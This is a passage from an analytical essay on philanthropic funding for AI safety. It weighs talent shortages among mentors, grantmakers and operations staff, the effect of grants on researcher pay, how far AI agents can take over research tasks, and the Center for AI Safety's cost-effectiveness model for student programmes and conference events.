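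Now suppose that only 88 applicants are good enough. Two more mentors are enough to take them all, so a third adds nothing. The bottleneck has moved from mentors to applicants. If the foundation finds more applicants, the bottleneck may move again, to jobs for the people who finish.

Something like this happened in American medical research. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical science, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, report that the number of postdocs, junior researchers who work in someone else's laboratory, grew rapidly while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. After the budget stopped growing, the share of first-time applicants who won a standard NIH grant fell from 20.5 percent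 in 2003 to 14.7 percent in 2006. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s to do so.

Freeman and Van Reenen also found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. One reason may be that rapid growth is disruptive. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, hiring 100 people in one year causes 100² = 10,000 units of disruption, while hiring 25 a year for four years causes 4 × 25² = 2,500. They conclude that budgets should rise gradually. That advice suits medical research better than AI safety, where a funder who expects dangerous systems within a few years might reasonably accept the disruption. The funder should still ask who will employ the people it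 trains once the growth stops.

### When money turns into pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the fact that if people are the only input, spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay. When the number of researchers can't change, all extra spending goes to higher pay. A single employer can still hire more researchers, but only by taking them from other employers.

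Romer calculated that if a researcher costs $200,000 a year to employ and equip, an extra $100 billion of American research spending would require 500,000 more researchers, and asked where they would come from. At the same cost per researcher, the extra $1.25 billion or so that philanthropists plan to spend on AI safety in 2026 would require 6,250 more people within a year. If too few people join the field, the rest of the money has to go to computing, higher pay or savings.

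The best-known evidence comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compared American scientists' pay with government research spending. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy. According to Romer's account, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If the same were true of AI safety, an estimate of 4 units of good per $1 million would shrink to about 3. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for employers who receive no grant, so some of them do less of it.

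Raising pay to attract one more person often means raising it for everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives the example of an organisation with 10 equally paid staff that needs a 10 percent rise to attract an eleventh. The rise costs one old salary for the existing staff and 1.1 for the newcomer, so the eleventh person costs 2.1 old salaries while the average is only 1.1. In general,

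cost of the next person = pay × (1 + 1/ε)

where ε is the percentage by which staff numbers grow when pay rises by 1 percent. If a 10 percent rise attracts only 2 percent more people, ε is 0.2 and the next person costs six salaries.

A funder also has to ask where that person comes from. Suppose the new mentor was supervising three fellows at another safety programme and will supervise four at this one. The foundation sees four more places, but the field has gained one. If the other programme then hires a replacement from a third programme, the third has a vacancy to fill, and so on until someone enters from outside the field or a job stays empty. The field gains the person who enters at the end, if anyone does, plus any improvement in how well people fit their jobs. Similarly, when one applicant beats another for a job, the field gains the difference in how well they would do it, plus whatever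 the rejected applicant does for safety instead.

Akcigit and colleagues cite a similar finding for American states, where research subsidies often just moved scientists from one state to another. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains why evaluations can miss the effect of subsidies on pay. A study that compares subsidized employers with unsubsidized ones will show the subsidized group growing, but if wages have risen for both groups, the increase cancels out in the comparison. A funder who judges grants by how fast its grantees grow makes the same mistake.

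Van Reenen adds that the supply of researchers isn't completely fixed, because people can immigrate. AI safety can also recruit from the rest of the AI industry, which is far larger, so I expect supply to respond more to pay than it did for American physicists. A good engineer who leaves an advertising company to work on safety adds to the supply. But the supply of people who already have years of experience in safety research is close to fixed in any one year, and mentors come from that group.

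### Three meanings of "talent constrained"

An organisation that calls itself talent constrained may mean that no suitable person exists at any wage, that suitable people exist but it can't tell who they are, or that it knows who they are but doesn't pay enough to hire them. 80,000 Hours advises naming the missing skill instead of talking about talent in general. It also points out that an organisation can be short of both money and people, or can have enough of both but lack management or a clear plan.

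If nobody suitable exists, higher pay is wasted. The funder can instead train people, reorganise the work so that it needs less of the scarce skill, or fund another pathway for now. Training may be slow. In the Danish model of Akcigit and colleagues, education subsidies do more for growth than research subsidies of the same cost, but only after about nine years. A fellowship is much shorter than a PhD, but it doesn't produce a mentor with five years' experience. A funder with a deadline is probably better off reorganising the work.

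If suitable people exist but are hard to recognise, the funder should pay for better selection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and reading the applications selects 40 of them along with 95 unsuitable people. Only 30 percent of these 135 are suitable, so an employer who is afraid of a bad hire may turn nearly all of them down and report a shortage. Giving each of the 135 a paid trial at $5,000 would cost $675,000. If the trial separated the two groups perfectly, each suitable person would cost about $17,000 to find, which is very cheap if the missing people are mentors with a shadow price of $200,000. A real trial would make mistakes, but it could make many and still be worth funding.

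Bertolotti and colleagues give some reason to think selection is worth this much. They estimate that within a major field of science, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. They also estimate that moving existing funding and time to the right people could raise output as much as a 40 percent increase in funding would. They treat these figures as plausible upper bounds, partly because the estimates rest on what researchers believe about their own productivity.

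If the candidates an organisation wants turn it down over pay, it should compare the full cost of a higher offer, including pay rises for existing staff, with what the new hire would add. Pay may not be the real obstacle, since people also refuse jobs because of the location, the manager or the work itself. The organisation can easily find out by asking those who declined.

The price that employers put on their current staff is a poor guide to the value of another hire. 80,000 Hours found that organisations would pay a lot to keep recent hires, but keeping someone avoids the cost, delay and risk of hiring again. Adding someone new involves all three, so the same organisation may sensibly decide not to hire.

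A real absence of suitable people is hard to distinguish from a failure to recognise them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Either unsuitable applicants or bad screening would produce this result. A funder could find out which it is by paying a random sample of rejected applicants to do a few weeks of the actual work. If a fair number do it well, the money should go into selection, and if hardly any do, it should go into training.

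## Which people and inputs are scarce in AI safety

A funder choosing between training, better selection and higher pay needs to know which jobs employers can't fill. The fullest public survey of hiring in the field is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In late April 2026, its author collected every relevant document they could find from roughly the previous three years, and drew on interviews with five senior operations staff. The author had been around the field for only four months, and warns that much of the material comes from a few sources, mainly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Both had reasons to talk about shortages, since MATS trains researchers and Coefficient was hiring grantmakers.

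I found no reliable count of how many people work in AI safety. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* made a rough estimate of 1,400 full-time workers by extrapolating from Stephen McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025. One of Coefficient's grantmakers replied that the true number is probably higher, because McAleese's estimates left out some company staff and academics.

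### Researchers and their supervisors

Junior researchers are in good supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, though it doesn't explain how it reached that range. Some people probably attend two fellowships and are counted twice. Even so, the fellowships may produce more graduates in one year than the field has workers, which a rough estimate puts at 1,400. Even if the field employed twice that many, it would have to grow by 70 to 90 percent to hire all the graduates.

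Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to the author's unpublished research. A person's chance of getting into at least one is higher, because they can apply to several. If every fellowship accepted exactly 3 percent, 2,000 places would mean about 67,000 applications. If each person applied to five fellowships, there would be about 13,000 applicants, and 15 percent of them would get a place.

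Many of these fellowships don't fill all their places. Poor selection may be part of the reason, since some programmes get thousands of applications per cohort and reviewers can spend very little time on each. Programme staff mostly don't trust AI models to screen applications, except to reject obvious mismatches. One suggestion is to send people who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship straight to the interview stage at another, which would cost far less than starting a new programme.

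Experienced researchers who can supervise others are much harder to find. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage makes organisations extremely selective about juniors, who must be able to contribute without much supervision. The shortage is plausible given how many mentors fellowships need. If each mentor takes four fellows at a time and two cohorts a year, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows need 250 to 310 mentors, around a fifth of a field of 1,400 people, many of whom are neither senior nor researchers.

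Research managers, who help researchers plan their projects and stay on track, also seem to be scarce. They don't have to be great researchers, so a funder could look for them among people who have run laboratories or engineering teams elsewhere. This is probably the easiest research shortage to fix by recruiting from outside the field.

### Security, policy and operations

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills. Very few programmes train people for AI security. But AI companies can pay for their own security staff, so their adverts are weak evidence of a shortage that philanthropy should fix. Demand could also change quickly. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Such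 models might replace some security specialists, or they might create so many urgent repairs that employers need more specialists.

The evidence is most limited for policy staff. The author found 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these programmes did not fill all their places. Unpublished data suggest that employers most want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and people with practical political experience. The most comprehensive public account dates from 2023, before much of today's AI policy work began.

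Policy jobs are also tied to places. People working on American policy usually need to live in or near Washington, and people working on EU policy need to live in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. A surplus of candidates in one capital therefore does little to fill vacancies in the other, which a single figure for "policy talent" would not show.

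In operations, organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. They find it harder to fill jobs that require some knowledge of AI safety, such as programme management, and hardest to fill senior roles such as head of operations. Candidates tend to lack either experience or commitment to the cause. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on several more researchers.

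People disagree more about how scarce field-builders are, meaning those who run fellowships, advise on careers and connect organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that almost no pools of experienced candidates exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a commenter doubted this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since they have no common job title or professional community. A second commenter found the claim astounding because environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing such work for decades. The Sierra Club, for example, has chapters in every American state. Both sides agree that the people exist, so a funder should pay for a recruiter before a training programme. Salaries may also matter, because students who run university AI safety groups are natural candidates but can usually earn more as researchers.

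Founders may be scarce too, but the author found no solid evidence either way. The author guesses that the field gains at most a few dozen organisations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much impact. No incubator seems to have reported a lack of promising founders. Incubators and funders may miss people who would run an organisation well but aren't researchers, because they look for credibility, which people usually gain through research fellowships. Muehlhauser thinks Coefficient can find more founders if its grantmakers spend more time searching, and says that much of its success so far has come from people outside its networks.

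### How many grantmakers there are

The usual estimate of 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent AI safety grantmakers worldwide comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). It counts people who investigate and recommend grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. Other writers have since repeated the 30 to 60 range from Hazell without making their own count.

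If philanthropists spend the planned $1.8 billion in 2026, 30 to 60 grantmakers would each direct an average of $30 million to $60 million, while 70 to 90 would each direct $20 million to $26 million. These are large sums for one person to investigate, but they don't prove that grantmakers are scarce, because renewing a $20 million grant to a familiar organisation can take less time than assessing twenty strangers who want $50,000 each.

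Hazell offers more direct evidence that grantmakers are scarce. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or left waiting, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. The AI governance team also paused an open call for proposals, partly to free staff to look for projects themselves. Some of the proposals would have looked worse after a full investigation and failed anyway, but a shortage of grantmakers should still produce a queue of promising applications like this one.

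### The team that tripled

The best numerical clue to which inputs are scarce comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), a team member reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thinks its impact per dollar stayed about the same for both its best and its marginal grants. Coefficient's later totals of $46 million and $157 million show almost the same rate of growth.

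If the team had already been funding every good technical project at $40 million, we would expect the next $100 million to have gone to clearly worse ones. Unless the team has badly misjudged its grants, it was leaving good projects unfunded in 2024. This is some evidence against the idea that the field had run out of useful things to fund.

It is harder to say that the new staff caused the growth, because Coefficient's budget was growing too. According to Coefficient Giving, its total giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025, and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million. A 50 percent rise across the organisation can't explain a 3.5-fold rise in one team's grants. But Coefficient's leaders may have decided to put much more money into technical safety and hired people to spend it. In that case, the growth in grants doesn't show whether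 the team had been short of money or staff.

The supply of projects was probably growing too, as more researchers finished their training. Grants can also get bigger. Mendel says Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something that ambitious without the grant. The grantmaker's time clearly mattered there, although Theorem's success with investors does not measure how much safer it makes AI. A team could also raise its total by renewing old grants at twice the size, which takes little extra staff time.

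The claim about impact per dollar is the weakest part of the evidence. The people who chose the grants also judged them, within a year or so, and reported the result in a post meant to attract job applicants. Suppose the additional $100 million really did half as much good per dollar as the original $40 million. The average would fall to

(40 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 140 = 64 percent

of its old level. A team could easily miss a drop of that size, given that two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels recommended amounts for the same organisation that differed more than 80-fold. The team was also tiny. After the expansion it had only three grant investigators, so one unusually good hire could account for much of the change.

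Staff and money also grew together at Longview Philanthropy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that it went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

Coefficient could run a better test with its own records. Muehlhauser says its hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, so it could compare teams that filled their vacancies with teams that had similar budgets but didn't. If the understaffed teams gave away much less than they had planned, staff were the limit. If they gave away as much as the fully staffed teams, and their grants later looked just as good, the shortage was less serious than they thought.

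### Would another grantmaker move $30 million?

Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

A new grantmaker is worth much less than the $30 million of grants they might direct in a year, because most of that money would still do some good later without them. If a dollar given a year late does 80 percent as much good, directing $30 million on time is worth as much as $6 million of grants, which is still many times a grantmaker's salary. But $30 million is about the low-end estimate of what the average grantmaker will direct this year, and the next one may add less than the average, especially if training them takes time from experienced colleagues.

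One commenter, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doubted that the money needs to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He said SFF's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same. If he meant $10 million each, the $50 million total would exceed the lower of Muehlhauser's two figures for a new hire's first year.

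Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient already funds almost all of the five. Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but said a good one might still have room for more money because it falls below the funding bar, wants to depend less on Coefficient, found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or is waiting for Coefficient to investigate. He also expects new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, whereas SFF mostly responds to applications.

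Two of his reasons, the delay in revisiting recent grantees and the queue, result from having too few grantmakers, but they are the easiest to fix without hiring. Coefficient could give trusted organisations larger grants at each renewal, with a simple rule for releasing more if they grow faster than planned. This would show how much of the delay comes from having too few staff and how much from the way Coefficient uses them, though $50 million is only 5 percent of the billion dollars.

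A different commenter divided the estimated 1,400 people working in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people for each. If a typical organisation has about ten people, a figure the commenter got by asking Claude, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. That doesn't sound like an overwhelming workload, especially since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that need no grants.

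One of Coefficient's grantmakers replied that the useful comparison is with people who could work in AI safety if someone funded them. Much of a grantmaker's job is bringing such people in, and even renewals can involve advice on hiring and strategy. The commenter wasn't convinced, because by that standard almost anyone might count as a potential worker and no number of grantmakers would be too many.

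The funding figures support the grantmaker's side. Dividing $1.8 billion by 1,400 workers gives about $1.3 million each. Even if half of the money is double-counted or meant for other causes, the rest is far more than the existing field could spend on salaries. Most of it has to pay for new people, new organisations or computing, or else stay in the bank, and finding new people and organisations takes more work than renewing old grants. But grantmakers may not be able to find enough of them. Another commenter thinks the value of hiring more grantmakers depends mainly on whether this active style of grantmaking works, and suspects that it is very hard. So far the public evidence that it works is a handful of successes that the funders themselves picked out, such as Theorem.

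Several people asked why Coefficient doesn't spend less time on each grant. This would make more sense when staff are scarcer than money, because the funder should then care more about good done per hour. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year, and a 40-hour investigation leads to a grant that does 10 units of good on average, while a 20-hour one leads to a grant that does 7. In a year, 40 longer investigations would produce 400 units of good, and 80 shorter ones would produce 560. The shorter investigations do more good only if there are at least 58 worthwhile projects to investigate (58 × 7 = 406) and enough money to fund them, and if the average of 7 includes any harm from grants that a longer investigation would have prevented. Legal and administrative costs also rise with the number of grants, even if the grants are small. One commenter has the impression that funders in the field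 are already less rigorous than they were a year ago.

Coefficient could also lower its hiring standards. Mendel says the team would accept a slightly lower bar to fill its vacancies, but he fears that a much lower one would do diffuse, long-term damage, and he admits the team may have the balance wrong. Managers' time is also scarce, according to Muehlhauser, who says that generalist grantmakers often do well straight out of university, but that Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more experienced people to manage them. This sounds like the training programme with too few mentors, so managers may be Coefficient's scarcest staff.

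### The applicants who were turned away

Talk of a shortage annoys people who have applied for these jobs and been rejected. In May, Muehlhauser announced that Coefficient had extended its deadline because it didn't have enough applications. Coefficient later told unsuccessful applicants that it had received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection letter one of them posted. Another commenter accused organisations in the field of playing status games by encouraging everyone to apply and then rejecting nearly everyone for lack of "fit".

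A pool of 1,500 applicants might include three suitable people or three hundred, so the number of applications doesn't show whether suitable people are scarce. Mendel says he was the only candidate left when he got his offer. Most people who know the field well enough already have research jobs that they don't want to leave. An outside critic of Coefficient's technical grants sent it a list of about ten people he would trust to choose better ones, and found that many of them wouldn't give up their current work but would be interested in giving out Coefficient's money part-time.

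Applicants can fairly complain that organisations advertise "we need more grantmakers" when they mean "we need a few people with rare skills, and will probably reject you". This vague advertising takes up thousands of hours of applicants' time, some of which they would have spent on AI safety.

Coefficient should be able to find out whether it is rejecting good candidates. One commenter suggests letting more people start by making very small grants, then giving the best of them larger budgets. Coefficient could give 20 applicants it narrowly rejected $100,000 each to allocate, and have experienced grantmakers rate the results without knowing who chose what. This would cost $2 million, much of which would go to decent projects anyway, and would provide better evidence than another round of interviews. If several of the 20 did as well as Coefficient's own staff, its hiring bar would be too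 high or would select for the wrong things.

### What AI agents can take over

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may now relieve some of the shortage of research labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish, without help, the tasks that its researchers give them. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over during this period, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

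The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Some of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report.

| Kind of task | Finished without help | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Infobae |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Infobae |
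| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% | Infobae |

The 29 percent matters most for AI safety, because much safety research consists of building tests for dangerous behaviour. The 72 percent is good news for mentors, who spend part of their time answering technical questions. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, describes teams whose help sessions drew fewer researchers this year, and one team that stopped holding them. If agents also reduce how much help fellows need, each mentor might be able to supervise more fellows.

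METR, which tests what AI models can do, reports much more impressive results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

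Yet OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their time horizon at work is roughly a ninth of METR's best figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats this gap as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But the two measurements differ in more than realism. METR gives models self-contained tasks with clear answers, while OpenAI's researchers can give agents vague requests, and OpenAI counts a task as a success only if the agent finished it unaided. For a funder, OpenAI's numbers are the better guide to how much of a researcher's week agents can take over now, while METR's are better for judging how fast that is changing.

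### Judgement, supervision and computing

METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers named the main ideas behind the company's two latest models, they credited all of them to people. A researcher at OpenAI had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

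Agents also need people to check their work. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

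Suppose a senior researcher spends 60 percent of the week writing code and running experiments, and 40 percent choosing questions and judging results. If agents took over the first part completely, the researcher could do at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects. If checking the agents takes a third of the time they save, the gain falls to

1 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.67 times

After that, faster agents hardly help, but another person with good judgement does. Agents would therefore make senior researchers more valuable while replacing some of the work that fellowships prepare juniors to do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that AI is already shifting demand towards experienced people. But juniors become experienced partly by doing the work that agents are taking over.

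It is less clear when computing power will become the limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas, and found none that seemed likely to slow the company within the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the public test scores fit a speed-up of about 1.4 times, once one allows for an unusually large training run.

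Unlike Anthropic, independent safety groups have to pay for computing out of grants. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used around $23,000 or more. Over 250 working days, the median is $600,000 a year, several times what it costs to support a fellow. Prices may fall, and a careful group could get much of the benefit for less. But at October's median usage and prices, the foundation's whole $10 million would pay for one year of agents for 16 researchers, not including their salaries.

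## The expected value of investing in the field

Instead of paying for AI agents, the foundation could spend its $10 million on training people who may do research for decades. But most of that research comes years later, some of it would have happened anyway, and new researchers need mentors, who are already scarce. To compare the programme with a research grant, a funder has to estimate how much research it adds:

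research years per $1 million = participants × change in the chance of a research career × years worked × ability × relevance × time discount ÷ cost in $ millions

The participants' ability is measured relative to an average researcher, and the relevance of their subject is measured relative to some standard subject. The time discount lowers the value of later work.

Suppose the programme with 80 fellows and a budget of $8 million raises each fellow's chance of a research career from 50 to 70 percent. If each new researcher works for ten years, and research loses 20 percent of its value with every year of delay, the ten years are worth about 4.5 years of research today. With average ability and an ordinary subject, the programme adds

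80 × 0.2 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 9

research years per $1 million. If 65 percent of the fellows would have become researchers anyway, instead of 50 percent, it adds only 2.25. Nobody can observe what the fellows would have done without the programme.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned a detailed model of this kind. The model measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

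*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is how much an hour of someone's work is worth compared with an hour of a research scientist's. The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts, and the benefit is its value with the programme minus its value without it.

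In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and working from year 2 to year 60. The programme moves them from subjects that CAIS thinks have little relevance to safety, which score 0, to adversarial robustness, which scores 1. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten of them add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. All the value comes from changing what they work on, because the example assumes that the programme doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist.

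The model then replaces these simple assumptions one step at a time. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step for four student programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme with scholarships for high school students, and the stipends paid undergraduates to do safety research.

| After adding | Atlas | Undergraduate course | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
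| Chance of each research job, and its value | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

In the first row, every participant still adds 1.16 QARYs, so the differences come only from cost. Atlas cost about $80,000 per student and the stipends about $2,000. In the second row, a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. The stipends gain the most because, in the model, far more of those students become researchers.

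Every score rises in the third row, mainly because some students move to subjects that CAIS rates far above adversarial robustness. The scores fall again in the last row, by a factor of about 50 for the course and the stipends and about 70 for Atlas, which had the youngest participants. The student group's score falls by a factor of only about 20, because some of its members are already PhD students and start research soon.

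The modellers asked Atlas's main organisers for their views, but the organisers were too busy, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. They also counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims.

CAIS applied the same model to events for people who already do research, including a workshop and a social at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For comparison, it estimated the value of paying a talented scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to study trojans. Trojans are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in an AI model.

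| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *PhD student, funded directly* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Scientist, funded directly* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
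| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

### Why a party beats a fellowship 6,000 times over

Most of the gap between the social and Atlas comes from cost. In the model, the social produces 3.5 times as much research as Atlas for about 1/1,700 of the money. Because the cost is so small, leaving something out of it can change the score a lot. The model includes some staff hours, but if the $5,200 leaves out one month of an organiser's time, worth perhaps $15,000, the score falls from 29,000 to about 7,400. Other people had also already paid to bring the guests to the city for the conference.

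The benefit comes from a tiny assumed change in a few hundred people. The model assumes that the guests' later research became more relevant by about 0.05, on the scale where adversarial robustness scores 1. It counts the average guest as about 2.2 scientists, because some are professors. After discounting and the chance of leaving AI, it shrinks a 60-year career to about 4.3 years. So each guest adds roughly

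0.05 × 2.2 × 4.3 ≈ 0.5 QARYs

or half a year of research for attending a party. The model counts anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes. A reader who traced the figure through the code found it surprising, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it, since a change of 0.05 in the relevance of someone's career would be invisible in a survey.

People who had worked on the events produced these inputs by guessing what participants studied before and after. When another reader asked about the guesses, the modellers agreed that the process was far from perfect and said they would want to survey participants in future. They also argued that the guesses hardly affect the ranking of the three professional events, because the assumed effects differ only about twofold while the cost per participant differs about 20-fold. The reader replied that this doesn't help if one event really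 changes 100 times as many careers as another, which seems right because the twofold difference is itself a guess.

A funder can't spend much on socials, either. The foundation's $10 million would pay for about 1,900 socials, and there aren't that many suitable conferences. Even for the workshop, additional money would produce less per dollar than the average. CAIS modelled a cheaper version with $75,000 less in prizes, which would cost $35,000 and produce 250 QARYs instead of 360. The additional $75,000 therefore produces 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

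The scores also depend heavily on CAIS's opinion of which research matters. It rates work on trojans as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and work on power aversion (keeping AI systems from seeking power) as 100 times as relevant. When CAIS modelled a slightly cheaper version of the Trojan Detection Challenge on power aversion, the score rose from 390 to 9,900, mostly because of the higher relevance rating. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* warns that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a result by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, most scores barely moved when the modellers varied labour costs, fixed costs or job prospects.

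The foundation also can't use QARYs to compare training with its policy grant. CAIS points out that the unit gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a programme that trained excellent policy staff would score zero.

### Objections to the comparison with direct funding

One reader couldn't see how a single year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 research years. The modellers explained that they had assumed a scientist with 10 times the average ability, working on a subject with 10 times the standard relevance, which makes 100. Discounting within the year and slightly less than peak productivity reduce this to 84. For the PhD student they gave a rough version of the sum:

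100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 years × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5

and more exact inputs bring the answer below 9.

This answers the reader's question but also shows that the comparison is uneven. The students in the other programmes have about average expected ability, while the scientist has 10 times the average. With average ability, the scientist would score 17 instead of 170, slightly below the undergraduate course. Another reader looked for the factor of 10 in the published code and found every ability setting equal to 1. The published 84 depends on the factor, so it presumably enters somewhere else, but anyone reusing the model should find out where.

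The direct grants also look good because the model assumes that, without the money, the scientist would do research irrelevant to safety. Real applicants would often do some safety work anyway. A grant would lose only a tenth of its value if the scientist would otherwise have worked on adversarial robustness, but all of it if another funder would have paid for the same work on trojans.

A third reader wanted to know which inputs to each main result came from the opinions of CAIS staff and which came from evidence the programmes had gathered. A funder should ask the same about any such model. The number of students and the cost of a stipend are easy to check, but the result depends much more on a guess about what the students would have studied otherwise.

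### Research now or research later

The model discounts the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay. CAIS bases this rate on how new research fields grow. If a field had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20 percent more researchers, so people who start early have more influence than those who join once the field is crowded. CAIS thinks even 30 percent is plausible, and shorter timelines to dangerous AI would also raise the rate.

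Other people prefer later research, because the most useful safety work may need more advanced AI models to study. Eight years is roughly how long a student partway through university takes to finish a PhD. At a 20 percent discount, a year of research eight years from now is worth

0.8⁸ = 0.17

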